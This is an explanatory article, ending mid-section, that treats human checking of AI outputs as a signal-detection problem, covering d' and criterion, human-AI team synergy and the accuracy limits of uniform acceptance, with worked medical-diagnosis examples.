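# Human detection of AI errors as a signal-detection problem

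## What does it mean to treat checking an AI as a detection task?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence. Psychologists and engineers developed it in the 1950s for observers who had to report faint tones or blips on a radar screen, and others later applied it to medical diagnosis, memory research and other fields. More recently, researchers have applied it to people who check AI outputs and have to tell right ones from wrong ones. The theory describes a checker's performance with two numbers, one for how well they separate the two kinds of output and one for how readily they accept outputs of either kind.

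A dermatologist might look at a photograph of a mole that software has classified as malignant, then accept or overrule that classification. This is an accept/reject procedure, in which an AI gives an output and a person decides whether to adopt it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside experts. Two of the ten datasets they reanalysed come from dermatologists in roughly this position.

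The dermatologist faces two tasks. The first-order task is to decide whether the mole is malignant, which the software also attempts. The second-order task is to decide whether the software is right about this mole, and it exists only because the software has already given an answer. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the answer to one question determines the answer to the other. If the software called the mole malignant, for example, anyone who knows that it is malignant also knows that the software is right. But the dermatologist can approach the second-order task with evidence that isn't in the photograph, such as the software's stated confidence or its past trouble with blurred images.

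Success at diagnosis also doesn't guarantee success at detecting the software's errors, or vice versa. A dermatologist who correctly diagnoses 80 moles in 100 without help may still miss most of the software's errors, if people tend to misdiagnose the same moles as the software. And when there are more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor who rightly rejects the software's answer of "melanoma" still has to work out what the mole is.

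### Four outcomes and two rates

Each case lands in one of four cells, depending on whether the output was correct and what the person did with it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output correct | Hit | Miss |
| AI output incorrect | False alarm | Correct rejection |

"False alarm" is an odd name for accepting a wrong diagnosis, since no alarm goes off. The term comes from experiments in which people answered "yes" or "no" to whether there had been a tone, and a false alarm was a "yes" when there hadn't been one. Here, accepting a diagnosis counts as a "yes", so accepting a wrong one is a false alarm.

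The hit rate (HR) is the share of correct outputs that the person accepts. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect outputs that the person accepts. Suppose the software diagnoses 80 moles correctly and 20 incorrectly, and the dermatologist accepts 72 of the correct diagnoses and 8 of the incorrect ones. Then HR is 72/80, or 0.90, and FAR is 8/20, or 0.40. The other two cells, the rejection rates, follow from these because each row sums to one. For example, a dermatologist who accepts 90% of the correct diagnoses rejects the other 10%.

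Each rate is divided by the total of its own row, so neither depends directly on how often the AI is right. This makes it easier to compare people who work with different systems. The rows can include every output or only the disagreement cases, in which the person's own first answer differs from the AI's. Berger and colleagues assume that people don't change their minds when the AI agrees with them, so in their formula the two rates affect team accuracy only where the person and the AI disagree. A hit rate over all outputs will usually be much higher for the same behaviour, because it includes the many cases where the AI's answer matched the person's first answer.

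### From the two rates to d' and c

The dermatologist looks at the mole, the software's diagnosis and anything else on the screen, and forms an impression of how right the diagnosis seems. The signal-detection model behind the numbers treats this impression as a single quantity, which is higher when the diagnosis seems more convincing. The impression is noisy, so the same diagnosis of the same photograph might seem slightly more or less convincing at another time.

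Impressions of correct outputs vary around an average, and the standard model assumes that they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Impressions of incorrect outputs vary in the same way around a lower average. The two curves overlap because some wrong diagnoses look convincing, such as when a harmless mole with a ragged border is labelled malignant, and some right ones look strange. An impression in the overlap could have come from either kind of output.

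The dermatologist therefore needs a threshold, and accepts any output whose impression lies above it. The part of the correct-output curve above the threshold is the hit rate, and the part of the incorrect-output curve above it is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves move further apart.

We can turn this picture into numbers with the z-score. For any share p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

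Let d' (pronounced "d-prime") stand for the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it this way and calls the version with equally wide curves the basic equal-variance model. Put the zero point halfway between the averages, and let c be the position of the threshold relative to it. The correct-output curve then has its middle at d'/2 and the incorrect-output curve at −d'/2, which gives

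z(HR) = d'/2 − c

z(FAR) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting one line from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The measure d' is called sensitivity. Medicine uses the same word for a different quantity, the share of sick patients whom a test catches. The measure c is called the criterion. A negative c means that the person readily accepts outputs, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to accept them. When c = 0, the share of correct outputs the person rejects equals the share of incorrect outputs they accept.

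In a hypothetical example, a lenient reviewer accepts 84% of correct outputs and 50% of incorrect ones, while a strict reviewer accepts 50% of correct outputs and 16% of incorrect ones.

| Reviewer | HR | FAR | z(HR) | z(FAR) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The lenient and strict reviewers are equally good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, but a manager who counted how often each made the right call would probably think otherwise. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases, the lenient reviewer makes the right call 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.50) and the strict one 57% (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.84). With an AI that is right in only 20% of cases, the strict reviewer scores 77% and the lenient one 57%. With an AI that is right half the time, both score 67%, so the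 manager would see no difference between them, even though the lenient reviewer accepts half of all errors and the strict one rejects half of all correct outputs.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of human-computer interaction tend to report either accuracy or how often people agree with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether a design has moved the person's threshold.

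Some authors give the threshold as a likelihood ratio, β, instead of a position. β is the height of the correct-output curve divided by the height of the incorrect-output curve, both measured at the threshold. In the equal-variance model, it equals e^(c × d'). The lenient reviewer's β is about 0.61, so this reviewer accepts some outputs whose impressions are more typical of incorrect outputs than of correct ones. The strict reviewer's β is about 1.65, so this reviewer accepts only outputs whose impressions are considerably more typical of correct outputs.

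A reviewer can be plotted as a point on a graph with FAR on the horizontal axis and HR on the vertical axis. As the threshold moves from very strict to very lax with d' held fixed, the point traces a curve from the bottom left corner, where the reviewer accepts nothing, to the top right, where the reviewer accepts everything. This curve is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, a name that also comes from radar. For d' = 1, it passes through (0.16, 0.50) for the strict reviewer, (0.31, 0.69) where c is zero, and (0.50, 0.84) for the lenient reviewer.

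A larger d' bows the curve towards the top left corner, which represents perfect detection. At d' = 0 the curve is the diagonal, where HR equals FAR. People on the diagonal accept correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, whatever that rate is. We call this uniform acceptance. Under uniform acceptance, someone who accepts 90% of outputs looks trusting and someone who accepts 10% looks vigilant, but neither is distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones.

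A single hit rate and false-alarm rate can't show that the bell-curve model is wrong, because the formulas turn any such pair into a d' and a c that fit it perfectly. To test the model, an experimenter has to observe the same people at several thresholds, for instance by asking how confident they are. If the equal-variance assumption fails, there are measures other than d'. Separating d' from c is still useful for telling two kinds of failure apart, even where the curves are only roughly right.

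### Which outcome counts as the signal?

In signal detection theory, one of the two states of the world has to be the "signal", and researchers on AI oversight haven't settled on which. Berger and colleagues take correct advice as the signal, as in the table above. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the error as the signal, so sensitivity is the ability to spot errors and response bias (the paper's term for the criterion) is the tendency to report them. Berger and colleagues say they follow Langer and colleagues' conception of the task, and they do, except that they use the opposite state as the signal.

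Luckily the choice is almost harmless. If the error is the signal, a hit is the rejection of an incorrect output, and its rate is 1 − FAR in the old notation. A false alarm is the rejection of a correct output, at a rate of 1 − HR. The bell curve is symmetrical, so z(1 − p) = −z(p), and the new sensitivity is

z(1 − FAR) − z(1 − HR) = −z(FAR) + z(HR) = d'

It is the same d' as before. The new criterion is

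−½ [z(1 − FAR) + z(1 − HR)] = ½ [z(FAR) + z(HR)] = −c

which is the old one with its sign flipped. Relabelled, the lenient reviewer has a hit rate of 0.50, a false-alarm rate of 0.16, a d' of 1 and a c of +0.5. The reviewer hasn't changed. Being ready to accept an output and being slow to call it an error are the same disposition. The trap is for readers who compare papers, because "conservative" describes a person who rarely takes advice in one convention and a person who rarely objects to it in the other. From here on the correct output is the signal, and a negative c means readiness to accept.

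A more serious difference arises when the signal is an event in the outside world, such as a mole being malignant. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* gives the classification system and the human separate d' values, which measure first-order ability: how well the software or the doctor tells malignant moles from harmless ones. Changing the sign of either value does not turn it into a measure of how well the doctor catches the software's mistakes.

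### Where the idea came from

The idea of detecting correctness rather than tones is nearly as old as signal detection theory. In 1959 Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner distinguished what they called type 1 detection, in which a listener says whether there was a tone, from type 2 detection, in which the listener says whether their own answer was right. Galvin and colleagues worked through the mathematics of type 2 tasks in 2003. One awkward result is that an observer who judges their own answers from the same evidence that produced them does not generally have two bell curves of equal width.

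Checking an AI is like a type 2 task, except that the person judges the AI's answer instead of their own. This should make errors easier to detect, because a listener who misheard a sound must judge their answer using the same faulty hearing, whereas a dermatologist can examine a mole independently of the software. How much it helps depends on how differently the person and the AI assess the evidence. Because the answer isn't the person's own, the type 2 mathematics also doesn't carry over unchanged, and using equal bell curves for AI outputs is a separate assumption.

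Engineers have studied a similar problem in systems that pair a human with an automated detector. Pollack and Madans studied such teams as early as 1964, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an article on collision warnings in aircraft. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed them in detail, using automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms as their cases. In these systems, an automated monitor tracks the process and raises an alert, and a human examines the data and confirms or disconfirms the alert, just as a person checking an AI accepts or rejects its output. Sorkin and Woods modelled the human and the monitor as two noisy channels with partly correlated noise.

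Sorkin and Woods's main result was that the alarm threshold that is best for the machine alone, which designers usually choose, does not give the best performance for machine and human together. The human's strategy interacts with the machine's threshold, so the threshold has to be chosen with the human's workload in mind. The analysis is theoretical and concerns alarms about physical processes, but it carries over easily enough to AI, where the system that performs best by itself may not perform best when paired with a human checker.

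The framework was slow to reach the debate on AI oversight, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* still describes it as a recent arrival in 2026. The most important step was a 2024 proposal by Langer and colleagues, whose motive was partly legal. Laws and guidelines around the world, including the European Union's AI Act, call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings but offer little guidance on what makes it effective. Langer and colleagues argue that oversight can't reduce risk unless the person reliably detects errors. They also argue that signal detection theory offers a way to sort the factors that affect detection, including features of the task, the system and the person, by whether they act on sensitivity or on response bias. Their paper is conceptual and proposes how to study the problem.

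Detection is also only part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, including Langer and Baum, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to reduce the risk. Sensitivity falls under knowledge. A dermatologist with a very high d' whose objections nobody acts on would lack the power to change what happens, and their hit rate would not show this.

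### Outputs that are unfair

Langer and colleagues use "error" to mean either an inaccurate output or an unfair one. They call the application to inaccuracy straightforward, and for the mole it is, since a biopsy will usually show who was right. Sometimes it takes longer to find out. One of Berger and colleagues' datasets concerns predictions of whether an offender will be rearrested within three years. Once that time has passed, each case has an answer.

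There may be no such answer for unfairness. Signal detection analysis requires someone to sort the outputs into two categories, here fair and unfair, before anyone computes a rate. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the standard theory divides states of the world into non-overlapping categories of signal and noise, and they propose a version in which an event can be a signal to some degree. Their version helps with borderline cases, but not when people disagree about what counts as unfair.

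People disagree about what makes an algorithm unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a family of views on which fairness means treating like cases alike, though they differ over which similarities matter morally. On other views, an algorithm is unfair if it is inaccurate or if its workings are obscure. If obscurity makes a system unfair, a reviewer could examine a single output closely and find no sign of the unfairness.

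The best-known example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. *M57*, a course page from Dalhousie University, compares it against two fairness standards. COMPAS failed equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, because it labelled low-risk Black defendants as high-risk more often than other low-risk defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, correctly replied that it met predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to come true equally often in each group. Both standards describe groups of cases, so a reviewer who sees one defendant's score can't tell from it whether error rates are equal across groups.

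Somebody has to choose a standard first, as Langer and colleagues say, and that choice affects the measured sensitivity. In an invented example, a reviewer rejects 20 of 100 outputs as unfair. Under one standard, 20 of the outputs are unfair, and the reviewer has caught 14 of them and wrongly rejected 6 of the 80 fair ones. That gives a d' of about 2. Under a rival standard, a different set of 20 is unfair, and the reviewer has caught 4 of them and wrongly rejected 16 of the other 80. The reviewer has then rejected 20% of both the unfair and the fair outputs, so d' is zero. The reviewer's 100 decisions are the same in both cases, and d' differs only because the standard does.

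One can apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs, but any resulting d' depends on who chooses the standard of unfairness and what they choose. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers who gets to choose it for a system that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider might supply minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own test of unfairness, and the paper leaves open whether that test binds the overseer at the company using the system. It concludes that, for tasks like this, it becomes much harder to establish whether an overseer has relied too heavily on the system. For inaccurate outputs, one can mostly ignore the question of who sets the standard.

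### When does the team count as better?

Sensitivity and criterion describe the checking. Judging whether the checking was worth doing requires comparing the accuracy of the final decisions with a baseline. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses two terms from research on human teams for this comparison. Strong synergy means that the human and the AI together do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Weak synergy means that together they do better than one of the two but not both.

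An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss produced both weak and strong synergy. People classified items with the help of an AI that was right 73% of the time. The interface and participant pool stayed the same, and only the subject matter changed. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%. This is weak synergy, because the team did 14 percentage points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which is strong synergy because the team beat both the people and the AI.

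Many studies compare the human-AI team only with the human alone. That comparison makes sense where law or ethics rules out full automation. But Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that most people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams mean strong synergy, since otherwise one could use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

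## Why does accepting or rejecting everything alike never beat both members?

Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses 70% of moles correctly without help, and the software diagnoses 80% correctly. The dermatologist makes a diagnosis first and then sees the software's. If the two agree, the diagnosis stands. If they disagree, the dermatologist can't tell which diagnosis is right and adopts the software's half the time. On average, 75% of the final diagnoses will be right, which is better than the dermatologist alone but worse than the software alone. Adopting the software's diagnosis more often would raise the team's accuracy, but never above 80%.

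### The proof

Every case belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether both members are right, only the AI is, only the human is, or neither is. Writing each group as a share of all cases, the two members' accuracies are

a = both + AI only

h = both + human only

Let r be the rate at which the person adopts the AI's answer in disagreement cases. Acceptance is uniform if r is the same whether the AI or the person is right. The team then gets every case in the first group right. It also gets a share r of the "AI only" cases, where switching helps, and a share 1 − r of the "human only" cases, where switching hurts. It gets nothing from the last group, because the person only chooses between two wrong answers. So

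team accuracy = both + r × (AI only) + (1 − r) × (human only)

Splitting "both" into r × both and (1 − r) × both gives

team accuracy = r × (both + AI only) + (1 − r) × (both + human only) = r·a + (1 − r)·h

This is a weighted average of a and h, and a weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers.

The proof holds however often the two members are wrong about the same cases. The team formula that Berger and colleagues use gives the same weighted average when HR and FAR are both set to r, but it assumes that human and AI errors are independent. The average doesn't depend on that assumption, as these hypothetical sets of 100 cases show. In each, a = 0.80, h = 0.70 and r = 0.5.

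| Errors | Both right | AI only | Human only | Neither | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 |
| Often shared | 66 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 66 + 7 + 2 = 75 |
| Never shared | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 + 15 + 10 = 75 |

Correlation changes how many cases a perfect checker could get right (94, 84 and 100 respectively), but someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones gets 75 right whatever the correlation.

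The rate r doesn't have to be constant. A reviewer might accept nearly everything on Fridays and almost nothing on Mondays. The formula still holds with the reviewer's average rate, as long as the day is unrelated to who is right.

This result depends on the assumption that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer and then decided. From those counts, one can calculate that clinicians abandoned a shared answer in fewer than 1% of agreement cases in some studies and in about 14% in a study of spinal X-rays. The assumption is therefore usually, but not always, close to true. In a yes-or-no task, however, abandoning shared answers at random lowers accuracy when a and h add up to more than 1, because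 the two are then right together more often than they are wrong together.

One of the seven studies comes close to uniform acceptance. Radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer in 46 of the 284 cases where it was right (16%) and in 21 of the 223 where it was wrong (9%), or 13% overall. With r = 0.13, the formula gives a team accuracy of 76.8%. The radiologists' final accuracy was 77.3%, slightly above the 76% they scored alone but below the AI's 80%.

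### What it takes to beat both

Campagner and colleagues also prove that, in a yes-or-no task where the team keeps any answer the person and the AI agree on, the team beats both members if and only if two conditions hold. When the two disagree and the person keeps their own answer, the person must be right more often than the AI. When the person switches to the AI's answer, the AI must be right more often than the person.

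Uniform acceptance fails because it can't meet both conditions. If the person switches at random, the cases they switch on and the cases they don't are two random samples of the same disagreements, so whoever is right more often in one sample will, on average, be right more often in the other. The radiologists met the condition for switching, with 46 good switches and 21 bad ones, but not the condition for keeping their own answers, since they kept 202 right answers and 238 wrong ones.

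The conditions also rule out more than uniform acceptance. In terms of the two rates, they are

(1 − FAR) × (human only) > (1 − HR) × (AI only)

HR × (AI only) > FAR × (human only)

Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling the group sizes gives HR × (1 − FAR) > FAR × (1 − HR), which simplifies to HR > FAR. So a team that beats both members must have a d' above zero in the cases where its members disagree.

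A d' above zero isn't always enough to beat both members. In another of the seven studies, medical professionals read heart tracings. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted 41% of its right answers and only 14% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, but the AI alone scored 70%. The d' needed to beat both members depends on how accurate each one is.

Weak synergy is much easier to get, because whenever a and h differ, any r strictly between 0 and 1 puts the team above its worse member. If the AI is better than the human and a study compares the team only with the human alone, people who switch to the AI's answers at random will seem to work well with it.

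### When the person has no first answer

In many workplaces, people see the AI's output along with the case and never commit to an answer of their own. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, concentrate on this arrangement. When there are only two options, rejecting one means taking the other. Someone who accepts a share r of all outputs at random will be right with probability

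r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − a)

Here 1 − a replaces h, because a random rejection is right only when the AI is wrong. With a = 0.80 and r = 0.5, accuracy is 50%, compared with 75% for the dermatologist who diagnosed first. Random acceptance can reach at most 80%, by accepting everything. Weak synergy is still possible, but with these numbers it requires accepting more than about 83% of outputs. Accepting 90%, for example, gives 74% accuracy, which beats a dermatologist who scores 70% alone.

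All of this assumes, as Schoeffer and colleagues do, that the AI is right more than half the time. If an AI were right on only 30% of yes-or-no questions, rejecting all its outputs would give 70% accuracy, which could beat both members. However, few people would keep using such a system without reversing its answers.

The dermatologist with a first answer does better at r = 0.5 because that answer is evidence about whether the software is right. With independent errors, the dermatologist accepts 68 of the software's 80 correct diagnoses, or 85%, since 56 match the first answer and 12 come from switching. The dermatologist also accepts 13 of its 20 incorrect diagnoses, or 65%. This gives a d' of about 0.65 over all outputs, but zero in the disagreement cases. The dermatologist's own skill at diagnosis produces the whole difference, and the team still can't beat the software. A positive d'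 over all outputs therefore doesn't show that someone can tell who is right when they and the AI disagree.

### Rules that seem to break the result

Some very simple rules do beat both members, including rules that don't require anyone to examine the AI's output closely.

For example, a clinic might diagnose a mole as malignant if either the dermatologist or the software does. When the two disagree, the clinic then accepts all of the software's positives and rejects all of its negatives. Suppose 50 of 100 moles are malignant.

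| Moles | Both right | Software only | Dermatologist only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 16 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless | 43 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The software is right about 80 moles and the dermatologist about 70, as before. The rule, which calls a mole malignant if either of them does, is right about the 59 moles they both judge correctly and all 25 malignant moles they disagree on, for a total of 84. It works because the software's label predicts whether the software is right. When the two disagree, the software is right in 16 of the 18 cases it labels "malignant" but only 5 of the 14 it labels "harmless". The rule therefore accepts the software's label selectively, with a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. Campagner and colleagues note that such a rule suits common conditions, while the opposite rule, which requires both to call a mole malignant, suits rare ones.

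Accepting the software's answer only in easy cases can work the same way. Suppose the software is right in 57 of the 60 cases where it reports high confidence, and in 23 of the other 40. The dermatologist is right 70% of the time in both groups. Following the software when it is confident and the dermatologist otherwise gives 57 + 28 = 85 correct diagnoses. This works because the software's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability the AI's metacognitive sensitivity, and shows in a signal-detection model that a less accurate AI with more of it can sometimes help people more than a more accurate AI can.

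People can also follow the AI in some subject areas and ignore it in others. In the experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was better than people at hotel reviews and worse at bird photographs. With equal numbers of each, always following the AI on reviews and never on birds would give 77% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 68% for people alone. People wouldn't have to judge individual outputs, because they would decide whom to trust by subject.

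In each of these examples, the person's acceptance varies with a cue that predicts correctness. This is a form of discrimination, and it raises the hit rate above the false-alarm rate just as careful inspection would. The proof still applies within any group of cases that the person treats uniformly. Within the bird photographs, the rule can't beat the people, and within the reviews it can't beat the AI.

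A cue of this kind therefore helps the team beat both members only if the AI is better in some groups and the person is better in others. If the software had been right about 50 of the 60 confident cases and 30 of the other 40, it would have beaten the dermatologist in both groups. The same rule would then have given 50 + 28 = 78 correct diagnoses, compared with 80 for the software alone.

Using a cue can also make the pair less accurate than either member alone. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the members' stated probabilities into a yes or a no. They assume that these probabilities are calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They prove that any such rule will still sometimes do worse than the least accurate member, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. Uniform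 acceptance in disagreements doesn't carry this risk, because its accuracy is a weighted average of the two members' accuracies and so can't fall below the lower one. The theorem still allows one kind of collaboration with guarantees, in which one member identifies "obvious" errors made by the other.

### How much people accept and how well they choose

Schoeffer and colleagues separate how often people accept outputs from how well they choose which to accept. They call the share of all outputs that a person accepts adherence, A. In a yes-or-no task, any level of adherence allows a range of team accuracies, depending on which outputs the person accepts.

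Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the person accepts 90 of its outputs and rejects 10. The team gets 90 cases right if all 10 rejected outputs are wrong, and 70 if all 10 are correct. Someone rejecting at random will on average reject 8 correct outputs and 2 wrong ones, so the team will get 80 − 8 + 2 = 74 cases right.

More generally, let x be the share of all cases in which the person accepts a correct output. The person then accepts wrong outputs in A − x of cases and rejects wrong ones in 1 − a − (A − x). Adding the right decisions together gives

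team accuracy = 1 − a − A + 2x

The share x can't exceed either A or a, and it can't be lower than zero or A + a − 1. Putting in those limits gives the range that Schoeffer and colleagues prove, which one can write as

|1 − A − a| ≤ team accuracy ≤ 1 − |A − a|

The top of the range reaches 100% only when the acceptance rate A equals the AI's accuracy a, but matching them guarantees little. When both are 80%, the range runs from 60% to 100%, and accepting a random 80% of answers gives 68% on average.

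Low adherence can make it impossible to beat the AI. When adherence A is below the AI's accuracy a, the best possible accuracy is 1 − a + A, which is less than a whenever A < 2a − 1. This threshold is 60% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. In the first case, someone who rejects more than 40 of 100 outputs must reject more than 20 correct ones, which outweighs catching all 20 errors. With high adherence, beating the AI remains possible unless the person accepts everything, but the room for improvement shrinks. At 95% adherence, a person can catch at most 5 errors per 100 outputs.

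Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of people's choices, Q, which is the team's position within the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. They recommend it for comparing studies that use different AI models, but it isn't well suited to that. When people accept more often than the AI is right, Q is the share of their rejections that fall on wrong outputs. Someone rejecting at random would therefore score 0.2 with an AI that is right 80% of the time and 0.4 with one that is right 60% of the time, even though their d' would be zero with both.

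All these results for random choice are averages, and people in a small study can beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how likely this is by treating acceptance as a blind draw of marbles from an urn. With 10 outputs, 7 of them correct, someone who accepts 7 at random has an 18% chance of beating the AI. With 100 outputs, 60 of them correct, someone who accepts 95 at random has a 31% chance. So if a team narrowly beats the AI while accepting nearly everything, that is weak evidence that the person can detect the AI's errors.

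### Raising accuracy through adherence alone

When people accept an AI's outputs at random in a yes-or-no task, team accuracy rises by 2a − 1 for every unit of adherence, where a is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people who accept 60% of its outputs at random will be right 56% of the time, and people who accept 90% will be right 74% of the time. An explanation or a training course that only made people accept more outputs could therefore raise accuracy by 18 percentage points. Schoeffer and colleagues pointed this out in an earlier paper, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

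When people answer first, the gain from switching more often depends on the gap between a and h. In the hotel-review data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. By the weighted-average formula, each extra 10 points of random switching in disagreements would add 3.6 points of accuracy. Berger and colleagues conclude that these people would have done much better simply by taking more advice. In their book-review data, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%), so more random switching would have lowered their accuracy.

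Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical interventions for people working with an AI that is right 70% of the time. At first, people accept half of its outputs at random and are right half the time. Both interventions raise their accuracy to 60%. The first lowers adherence to 30%, and every output people still accept is correct. The second raises adherence to 90%, but every output people still reject is correct. The second intervention leaves people worse at choosing which outputs to reject, since rejecting 10% at random would have made them right 66% of the time.

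## How accurate can the team become at a given sensitivity?

Someone with a d' above zero can do better than random acceptance. How much better depends on their threshold and how often the AI is right. In the simplest case, there are two options and the person doesn't answer before seeing the AI's answer. For example, the software labels a mole malignant or harmless, and the dermatologist either accepts the label or flips it.

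The final diagnosis is right if the dermatologist accepts a correct label or flips an incorrect one, so

team accuracy = a × HR + (1 − a) × (1 − FAR)

Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x, which makes Φ the reverse of z. In the equal-variance model, HR is Φ(d'/2 − c) and 1 − FAR is Φ(d'/2 + c). This gives

team accuracy = a·Φ(d'/2 − c) + (1 − a)·Φ(d'/2 + c)

For the lenient reviewer (d' = 1, c = −0.5) and an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives the same 77% as before. We can ask how high the team's accuracy can go if d' stays at 1 and only the threshold moves.

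### The best threshold

Suppose the reviewer raises the threshold slightly. They now reject a few more outputs, all of which made an impression close to the threshold. The change helps if most of those outputs are wrong and hurts if most are right. At the best threshold, the two kinds are equally common among borderline outputs, which means that

a × (height of the correct-output curve) = (1 − a) × (height of the incorrect-output curve)

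The ratio of the heights is β, so the best β is (1 − a)/a. Since β equals e^(c × d') in this model, taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c* = ln((1 − a)/a) / d'

The reviewer should reject an output only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, given both how it looks and how often the AI is right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the odds that an output is correct are 4 to 1 before the reviewer looks at it. The reviewer should therefore reject it only if it looks more than four times as typical of incorrect outputs as of correct ones. If the AI is right half the time, c* is zero. If it is right more often, c* is negative and becomes more negative as d' shrinks, because weak evidence should seldom override a good record. This assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

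For a = 0.80 and d' = 1, c* is −1.39. At that threshold the reviewer accepts 97% of correct outputs and 81% of incorrect ones, and is right 81.4% of the time. The lenient reviewer, who accepts half of all errors, is therefore still too strict. With a d' of 1, a reviewer is more accurate than this AI only if c is below about −0.82, which means accepting at least 85% of its outputs.

The table gives the highest accuracy that the formula allows for several AIs. These are calculations, not experimental results.

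| AI accuracy | d' = 1 | d' = 2 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 84.6% | 93.5% |
| 80% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| 95% | 95.01% | 96.0% | 97.9% |

The same sensitivity adds much less accuracy when the AI is better. A d' of 1 adds more than 10 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 60% of the time, 1.4 points at 80%, and about a hundredth of a point at 95%. A d' of 2 adds almost 9 points at 80% but only 1 point at 95%.

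Part of the reason is that a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch. A checker can't raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate, 1 − a. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if people accept a given share of outputs, the range of accuracies they can reach is at most twice that rate, or 40 points for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

The best checker also catches a smaller share of the errors when the AI is more accurate. With a d' of 2, the best threshold catches 62% of the errors of an AI that is 80% accurate but only 32% of the errors of one that is 95% accurate, because a threshold that caught more would reject too many correct outputs. With a d' of 1 and the 95% AI, the best checker would reject about 6 outputs in 10,000, and only slightly more than half of those would be wrong. Halving the AI's error rate requires a d' of about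 2.2 if the AI is 80% accurate and about 2.8 if it is 95% accurate.

Participants' decisions in the baseline condition of one experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed fit this pattern. The AI was right 57% of the time, and participants accepted 67% of its correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 0.43. They were right 59.5% of the time, slightly more often than the AI and close to the formula's maximum of 60.3% at that d'. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the same d' could have added less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the AI's accuracy, even with a perfectly placed threshold.

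A badly placed threshold lowers accuracy far more than a well-placed one can raise it. When the threshold is neutral (c = 0), the formula reduces to Φ(d'/2), so the team's accuracy no longer depends on the AI's. A neutral reviewer with a d' of 1 is right 69% of the time whether the AI is right in 60% of cases or in 95%. To be more accurate than the AI, a neutral reviewer needs a d' of about 1.7 if the AI is right 80% of the time and about 3.3 if it is right 95% of the time.

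### When rejecting means keeping one's own answer

Now suppose that the dermatologist diagnoses the mole before seeing the software's label, and that rejecting the label means keeping the first diagnosis. HR and FAR now cover only the disagreement cases. Berger and colleagues add up the three ways in which the final answer can be right:

team accuracy = h·a + h·(1 − a)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)·a·HR

The terms are the cases in which both are right, the cases in which only the person is right and they stick to their answer, and the cases in which only the AI is right and the person switches. When errors aren't independent, one can put the actual shares in place of the products:

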